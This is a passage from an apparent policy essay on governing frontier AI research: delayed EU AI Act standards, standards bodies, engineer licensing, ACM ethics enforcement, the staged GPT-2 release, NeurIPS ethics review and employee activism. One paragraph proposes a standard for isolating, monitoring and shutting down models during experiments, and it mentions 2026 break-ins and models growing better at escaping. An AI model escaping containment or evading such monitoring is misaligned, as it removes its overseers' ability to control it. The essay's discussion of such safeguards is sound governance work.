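By then the EU had postponed the rules that depended on these standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the duties on high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those on AI inside products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028. The regulation cites two reasons for the delay. The standards were late, and some countries were slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act.

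Private committees were therefore partly responsible for delaying the law by 12 to 16 months. A legislature that relies on a private body for the details of a law gives that body something close to the power to postpone it, although nobody had granted these committees such a power. The new dates are at least fixed, so they won't move automatically if the remaining standards are late again.

None of this work deals with frontier models directly. The Act's only duties that begin during training fall on developers of general-purpose models, but as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for these models. It refers their developers to the code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* explains that EN 18286 is mainly for organisations that sell high-risk systems or put them into service. The standard will affect how a company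 develops a hiring tool, but not how its researchers look for a better training method.

### The case for relying on standards

Cihon argued in 2019 that AI developers should use the existing standards bodies instead of waiting for a new international institution, partly because this could build trust between rival laboratories. If they publicly committed to the same safety standard, each would learn something about the others' precautions without seeing their secret methods. Such commitments are attractive for any future treaty between the United States and China, which would otherwise depend on much more intrusive inspections.

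But Cihon explains why such a standard is unlikely to appear by itself. Companies adopt the Wi-Fi standard without any enforcement, because a device that can't connect to others is useless. A pollution standard is different, since the factory pays for the filter and its neighbours get the clean air. Safety in AI research is like pollution control. The further an activity is from a sale, the less the market rewards good behaviour, so Cihon thought standards for basic research would need a deliberate effort by AI researchers and outsiders.

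Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, go further and argue that private standards are a better way to govern AI than traditional regulation. They think standards bodies can try several approaches at once, draw on the people who know the technology best, adapt quickly, and work across borders. They admit that standards are voluntary and that industry can capture the process, but reply that critics should compare standards with real regulation, which also has serious faults, rather than with an ideal law that no legislature will ever pass.

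That is the right comparison, but the European experience counts against Mueller and Yoo's claim about speed. They could fairly reply that CEN and CENELEC were working to a legislature's order, and that a voluntary body could have started with easier subjects. Even so, ISO usually takes 18 to 36 months to produce a standard, which is slow. Mark and Scher estimated that a major American regulation would take up to 240 days, plus drafting time.

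Mueller and Yoo's historical examples, the internet and mobile networks, also support their case less than they suggest. Standards have been very successful there, but many of them let devices work together, so companies had their own reasons to write and follow them. Roberts and Ziosi note that AI models have little need to work together, and that OpenAI and some other advanced AI companies were largely absent from the standards committees. Cihon had made the same complaint about leading AI laboratories six years earlier.

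### Speed, industry influence and values

Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO and IEC write general requirements about management and procedure, which stay useful for years. Faster bodies, such as government AI safety institutes and the industry consortium MLCommons, would write the detailed tests. A standard might then require a developer to test for dangerous abilities, while a safety institute kept the list of tests up to date.

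Their evidence comes from one subject, bias in language models, and they warn against generalising from it. But the argument about speed seems at least as strong for frontier research. A compute threshold in a standard's first draft would be out of date before the standard was published. Even at Barnett's low estimate of progress, a developer could match a model at that threshold 18 months later with about a fifth of the compute.

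ISO has faster procedures, including one in which an outside organisation submits its own specification for approval. Roberts and Ziosi think these are still too slow for AI, and that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for a company to get its own practices adopted as the standard.

Industry influence is already a problem in the ordinary standards process. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay experts to spend 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five. Another estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to feel comfortable taking part. Multinational companies can also influence more than one vote by placing employees on several countries' committees.

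Others have some access to the process. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). Outsiders still find the process difficult to follow. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness.

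Wider participation would make the standards more legitimate but would probably delay them. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees complained that new members joined partway through and reopened questions the committee had nearly settled. Paying civil society experts to attend regularly would widen participation with less delay, since people who come to every meeting have less need to reopen old arguments.

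The objection about values is harder to answer with money. Engineers can test whether a child's car seat survives a crash, but it is harder to say what makes a dataset "representative". The Ada Lovelace Institute asks whether that is a question of mathematics, law or morality. Countries also disagree. An interviewee told Roberts and Ziosi that a system built to a common American rule of thumb for fair hiring would be illegal in Britain. AI research raises a similar question about how much risk to the public an experiment may carry, and a committee that accepts only technical objections is poorly suited to deciding it.

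An AI standard could specify how a laboratory should assess and record a risk, and leave a legislature to decide how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, doctors follow standards on matters of life and death, but courts can still find them negligent and regulators still decide which drugs they may use.

### Whether any standard governs research

No AI standard from these bodies appears to govern research itself. ISO/IEC 42001 covers the management of organisations, EN 18286 covers companies that supply high-risk systems, and most of the others define terms or describe how to test a finished system. A research team may have to follow some of them because of where it works, but none restricts what the team may research.

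Cihon wrote that standards for fundamental research approaches had no precedent. That is probably true of rules about which ideas scientists may pursue, but ISO has standards for how they carry out some kinds of research. ISO 14155 covers trials of medical devices on people, including how to plan them, protect the participants and report injuries. ISO 35001 covers laboratories that handle dangerous biological material.

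A similar standard for AI experiments seems feasible. It could describe how to isolate a model during a test, which permissions to give it, who monitors it and when to shut it down. It would apply to experiments before release and would have been relevant to the break-ins of 2026. The task would suit a standards body fairly well, because computer security already has methods for isolating software. However, the details would need frequent updates as models got better at escaping.

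The companies' planned standards authority might write such a document faster than ISO could, but ISO's version would have a better chance of acceptance in China, which has a vote in SC 42. Others would have to enforce either version. A government could require every laboratory that tests models above a certain size to comply, and a university could make compliance a condition of using its computers. The standard would make experiments safer but wouldn't slow capabilities research much, since a team that followed every precaution could still publish a method that made the next model more powerful.

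## Professional bodies, conferences and publishers

Researchers would have a strong reason to follow a standard for AI experiments if ignoring it could end their careers. Doctors and some engineers can lose their careers for ignoring standards, because a professional body or state board can stop them from practising. No such body can stop AI researchers from working, although learned societies, conferences and universities have some control over their reputations, publications and grants.

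### What doctors and engineers have

Established professions usually have a title that the law protects, required training, a public register, and a body that can remove people from it. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, an article in the Association for Computing Machinery's magazine, *Communications of the ACM*, describes the usual route to a licence for American engineers. A candidate needs an accredited four-year degree, an eight-hour exam on the fundamentals, four years of experience, a second exam and recommendations from licensed engineers. The state can later fine the engineer or take away the licence.

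A licence also makes it clear who is responsible. In 1981 the walkways of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed and killed 114 people. The main engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it (Sharma, 2025).

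Sharma wants a similar system for AI. Engineers would need a licence, preferably a federal one, to build commercial AI products. A board that included members of the public would set standards and discipline people who broke them. A licence would also help engineers refuse bad instructions. A hospital can't order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean negligent care. Similarly, if the profession prohibited publishing the weights of very capable models, Meta could not make its engineers do it.

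However, Sharma would leave research laboratories and open-source communities outside the licence, just as doctors who study new treatments in a laboratory are not practising medicine. This comparison is weak for AI because a new drug has to go through trials before doctors can prescribe it, whereas DeepSeek could put the mHC method straight into a released model. Licensing researchers as well would close this gap, but it would also shut out students and outsiders, who produce some of the field's useful ideas.

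Even a compulsory licence might not restrain capabilities research much. Courts in malpractice cases judge professionals by what other experts consider acceptable, and following a minority view is a defence if a responsible school of thought supports it. Sharma likes this rule because it leaves room for experiment. But AI researchers disagree deeply about whether making models more capable is dangerous, so almost anyone accused of reckless research could find respected colleagues to defend it.

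Professional ethics can also favour spreading knowledge. The American Medical Association condemns doctors who withhold new techniques for personal gain. Sharma hopes licensed AI engineers would also share their research more openly, which would weaken the largest companies. Barnett, by contrast, wants fewer people to learn how to train models efficiently.

### The licence that software engineers ignored

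Texas has protected the title "engineer" since 1937, and in June 1998 its licensing board added software engineering to the fields it covers, according to Communications of the ACM. The board had asked ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, the two main American computing societies, to help design an exam.

In May 1999 ACM's council called licensing software engineers premature and unlikely to make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM left its joint committee with IEEE because the committee had become too closely associated with licensing. Communications of the ACM gives two main reasons for ACM's opposition. Candidates would have had to study fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which have little to do with software. The public would also have taken a licence as a promise that its holder could produce reliable software, and ACM thought nobody knew enough to promise that.

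An ACM task force raised two further, practical objections to licensing. Examiners typically took three years to update an exam, which was too slow for computing. Nearly all states exempted engineers who worked for companies, so a licensing law would have covered consultants and teachers but hardly anyone who wrote safety-critical software. The same exemption would cover nearly every frontier AI researcher.

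The software engineering exam went ahead anyway in 2013. NCEES, the council that sets American engineering exams, reports that 81 candidates took it in its first five sittings. In April 2017 it had 15 first-time candidates, compared with 317 for chemical engineering, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). Nineteen people registered for April 2018, and the council dropped the exam after the April 2019 sitting.

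Candidates had little reason to take the exam. An NCEES official told NSPE that it is hard to attract people to an exam if the state boards don't regulate the profession. Years earlier, computer scientists at Rice University in Texas reported in Communications of the ACM that no student had asked them about licensing in four years, and that it was "basically invisible" in the state's software industry. This is good evidence that few people will seek a licence they don't need, but it is little help in judging a compulsory one.

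BCS, Britain's chartered institute for IT, can likewise discipline its members but can't stop them from working. It wants the government to make chartered status a licence to practise in key areas such as AI, according to UKAuthority's *BCS advocates that unethical tech leaders should be struck off*. BCS would gain members and influence from such a rule. In a YouGov survey of more than 2,000 British adults for BCS, 82% thought that people in high-impact AI roles should be professionally registered, according to the Engineering Council's *AI professionals should be professionally registered reveals new BCS report* (2025), but the question covered IT professionals in general rather than researchers. Another British institute, IST, already registers AI practitioners, but mainly offers them recognition and better career prospects.

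### Codes of ethics

Computing societies also have codes of ethics. Under ACM's code, members should avoid harm and take extraordinary care over the risks of machine learning. They should not deploy a system with unpredictable risks unless they keep reassessing those risks. That rule applies to deployment, so a researcher could follow it and still publish a method that made every later model more capable.

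Anyone may report a member to ACM, normally within 180 days. Under the procedure in force in August 2022, the chair of its ethics committee screened the complaint, and a preliminary inquiry could lead to a hearing before ACM's council. A penalty required the votes of three-quarters of the whole council. Possible penalties included a letter of admonishment, suspension, a ban from ACM's conferences or publications, and expulsion. IEEE can also suspend or expel members who break its code.

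According to Communications of the ACM, ACM received five to ten complaints a year under its code of ethics after updating it in 2018, and only two to five were within the code's scope and had enough evidence to investigate. The magazine also reports about 100 complaints a year to ACM's committee on plagiarism and publication ethics. It is easier to show that somebody copied a paper than that a training method will eventually harm the public. A ban from ACM's journals could damage an academic's career, but a company researcher could lose ACM membership and still keep their job and access to the company's computers.

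### Whether auditors could become a profession

Auditors may be easier to organise than researchers, because a law can require companies to hire an auditor. *Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, examines what it would take to turn AI assurance, which includes auditing and testing, into a profession. It draws on interviews with 15 practitioners and experts.

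The interviewees broadly agreed that an auditor needs technical and legal knowledge and experience managing risk. They disagreed about how much of each an auditor needs and who should certify auditors. Some wanted technical standards to make audits more consistent, while others had found that standards restricted what they could examine.

Groves and her colleagues recommend certifying auditors in separate tracks, since auditing banking software takes different skills from auditing social media. They don't think certification will solve all the industry's problems. A track for frontier laboratories could cover experiments and internal deployment as well as finished models, but certified auditors would still need access to all three.

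The study came out when governments were moving away from regulation, and its recommendation that the industry show clients how assurance helps their business as well as their accountability reflects this. That may be the only way to sell a voluntary service, but it adds to auditors' existing conflict of interest. Compulsory audits like those in Illinois reduce the need to sell assurance this way.

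### The staged release of GPT-2

Researchers also depend on publication, which conferences and journals partly control. Physicists tried to use this control in 1939, when Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. Under his scheme, *Physical Review* would record when it received a paper on nuclear fission, so that the authors got credit, but would delay printing it. The scheme failed because a French team published the key result in *Nature*. The following year, physicists succeeded in keeping a finding about graphite from German scientists.

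OpenAI tried something similar when it announced GPT-2 in February 2019. It worried that people would use the model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, so it released only a small version at first and planned to release larger ones gradually while it looked for signs of misuse. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes how other researchers responded.

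| Date in 2019 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI | Released a small version of GPT-2 |
| May | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | Released training code for Grover, a similar model built to write fake news, but gave the largest version only to researchers who asked |
| June | Connor Leahy, a German undergraduate | Announced a copy of GPT-2 and planned to release it, then changed his mind |
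| August | Two graduate students at Brown University | Released a model about as good as the full GPT-2 |
| September | Salesforce | Released a slightly larger model that was easier to steer |
| November | OpenAI | Released the full GPT-2 |

Shevlane estimates that the policy kept a model of this quality from malicious users for about four to seven months, which he calls a partial success. Hugging Face and the Israeli company AI21 held back their own large models, although AI21 thought the danger was exaggerated. Nvidia released the code for an even larger model but not the weights. OpenAI had no power over these companies. They followed its example partly out of respect and partly, according to people Shevlane interviewed, to avoid bad publicity.

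Leahy's case shows how persuasion can work. OpenAI's policy chief told him in detail how propagandists might use GPT-2, but he still leaned towards releasing his copy. A researcher at MIRI then argued that GPT-2 itself probably wouldn't do much harm, but that researchers needed to get used to being careful before they built something much more dangerous. Leahy agreed at once, because he didn't want to be the famous example of someone who broke the norm. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original, so the decision mattered less than he had thought.

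The Brown students never discussed their plans with OpenAI's policy team. Shevlane thinks this lack of coordination is almost inevitable in such a scattered field. In 2020 one leading conference, ICML, accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Each organisation had its own reasons to publish, and a delay ends as soon as any group capable of doing the same work decides to release it.

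Google made GPT-2 easier to copy. All the groups that reproduced the model trained their versions on Google's cloud service, and Google gave Leahy about $43,000 worth of free computing and the Brown students about $500,000 worth. One of the students thought Google wanted papers that would show off its chips, which were competing with Nvidia's.

By November OpenAI had found little evidence that people were using GPT-2 for disinformation, so the delay may not have prevented much harm. The episode is better evidence about cooperation than about danger. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, private and let customers use the model over the internet. This gave the company much more control, but it still published a paper on how it had built the model.

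### Ethics review at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began asking authors in 2020 to describe how their work might affect society. The idea came from a 2018 proposal by Brent Hecht and other computer scientists, who thought that peer review could make researchers acknowledge the harms of computing as well as its benefits. Critics had also attacked some papers from the 2019 conference, including one on a system that generated a picture of a person's face from their voice.

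About 90% of the 2020 papers included a proper statement, averaging seven sentences. Many authors resented the extra work. One said in a survey, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others found it useful to think about the question. An academic told Shevlane that authors chose safe subjects such as climate change because a reviewer who disagreed with them might reject the paper. Shevlane also heard concerns that companies' lawyers and publicity staff would check their researchers' statements.

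In 2021 the organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist for authors that included a question about whether they had discussed possible harms. They also recruited 105 ethics reviewers. The conference has kept this basic arrangement. Under its recent rules, a paper without a checklist can be rejected unread, ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the programme chairs decide what to do about the ethics reviewers' advice.

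NeurIPS has very rarely used its power to reject papers on ethical grounds. In 2020 ethics reviewers examined 13 papers and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds, while accepting about 1,900 papers. In 2021 it rejected one paper on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 for academic reasons. It accepted eight more on condition that the authors revised them.

Authors often revised the text without changing the research. One paper described a way to identify people from how they play chess, which might also work on their writing. The authors originally presented chess as a test case for a general technique. After the ethics review, they added a section that presented the work as a way to study privacy risks in a harmless setting, and the conference accepted the paper.

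Shevlane argues that peer review is badly suited to controlling dangerous capabilities because it considers one paper at a time. Most NeurIPS papers make a small improvement to shared methods, and nobody can trace later harm to any one of them. Backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, appeared in a 1986 paper, but its main effects came decades later. In 2020 the NeurIPS organisers let authors skip the impact statement if their work was very theoretical or general. Many methods papers could have used this exemption, probably including the one on mHC.

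A conference that took the danger of capabilities seriously would also have to reject many of its best papers. NeurIPS instead gave a best paper award to the GPT-3 paper, which OpenAI had delayed publishing for fear of speeding up AI progress. Organisers who rejected such papers would probably lose their authors, who can post their work online without waiting for review.

Judging by the evidence from 2020 and 2021, ethics review had almost no effect on how quickly powerful methods spread. It probably improved the treatment of people whose data the researchers used, and it may have changed what researchers chose to work on later, which Shevlane did not measure.

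Shevlane found that companies had more control over publication than conferences did, because they could tell their employees what to keep secret. He suggests moving the development of new capabilities into regulated companies, which would keep their methods as trade secrets, while academics focused on understanding AI systems and making them safer. This would slow the spread of dangerous methods, but it would also hide more research from outsiders and require a lot of trust in the companies. Shevlane discloses that he joined DeepMind after finishing his draft.

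### Review by universities

Universities can step in earlier than conferences, before research begins. American universities have committees that protect human research subjects, but under federal rules, these committees should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a research risk. Experiments on new training methods usually have no human subjects, so these committees don't review them. Biosafety committees review research on dangerous organisms, but no rule requires every university to have an equivalent committee for AI research.

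Stanford University created a process for reviewing the social risks of research funded by some of its own grants. Applicants to a large AI funding programme there have to write a statement about the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel from several disciplines reads the statements of projects that have passed scientific review. It can approve a statement or ask the researchers to discuss and revise their plans. The programme releases the money only after this process is complete.

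In 2021, Michael Bernstein and his colleagues, who designed the scheme, reported on its first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all respondents were willing to go through it again. The panel's most common concerns included harm to minority groups, unrepresentative data and misuse.

These results are encouraging for a scheme that takes researchers little effort, and a plan is much easier to change than a finished paper. But they come from the designers' own survey, which had no comparison group, and researchers who want more grants from the same programme have a reason not to criticise it. The results also don't show that the changes prevented any harm. Like the NIH's rules on recombinant DNA, the scheme depends on researchers needing the money.

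### Letters, refusals and whistleblowers

Researchers can also put pressure on their employers, most easily through an open letter. In October 2025 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI scientists, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. No leading developer stopped work as a result. The July 2026 letter from employees of frontier companies may influence lawmakers more, because the signatories knew first-hand how close their companies were to automating research.

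Refusing to work requires sacrifice, and it is easiest when the purpose of the work is obvious. A doctoral student told Shevlane that friends at Berkeley would probably ostracise anyone who worked on autonomous weapons. Yet many of them worked on computer vision, which is closely related to surveillance and defence, and the student said "no one thinks twice about that". A boycott of methods like mHC would be harder to organise, since hardly anyone would see a reason for it.

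Recent refusals have mostly concerned military customers. In 2025 Microsoft fired several employees who had protested against its work for the Israeli military. It withdrew cloud services from one Israeli unit only after newspaper reports. In February 2026 several hundred employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI soon made its own agreement with the Pentagon, and Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics hardware work, resigned over it. The employees in these cases objected to what customers would do with AI, and none tried to stop research that makes models more capable.

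Insiders have had more success when an official with legal power was already involved. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to consider their objections to a plan to end the nonprofit parent's control of OpenAI's business. In May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The attorneys general probably mattered more than the former employees, but the employees could explain from their time at the company why the nonprofit's control was important.

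Whistleblowers also have some legal protection. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has prohibited frontier developers from punishing employees who report a serious danger to the public or a breach of the law, if their job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees a way to report concerns anonymously. Researchers who work only on more efficient training might not qualify. They would often have nothing illegal to report anyway, because ordinary capabilities research is lawful. The paid rewards in Scher's proposals would have the same limitation until a law or treaty restricted the research itself.

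Companies can do without most of the institutions in this section. If NeurIPS had rejected the mHC paper, DeepSeek could still have put it online and used the method in V4. If Stanford had refused to fund the project, DeepSeek would have paid for it. No company needs its researchers to hold a professional title, and a company that wants to keep a method secret doesn't need a publisher.

An AI company needs its researchers, at least for now. If David Luan was right about how few people are essential, a fairly small group could delay a company by refusing to work on a frontier model. They would have to agree on what to refuse, and rivals would try to hire replacements or carry on without them. Their bargaining power is also likely to shrink as AI models do more of the research, because a company will lose less when its researchers walk out.
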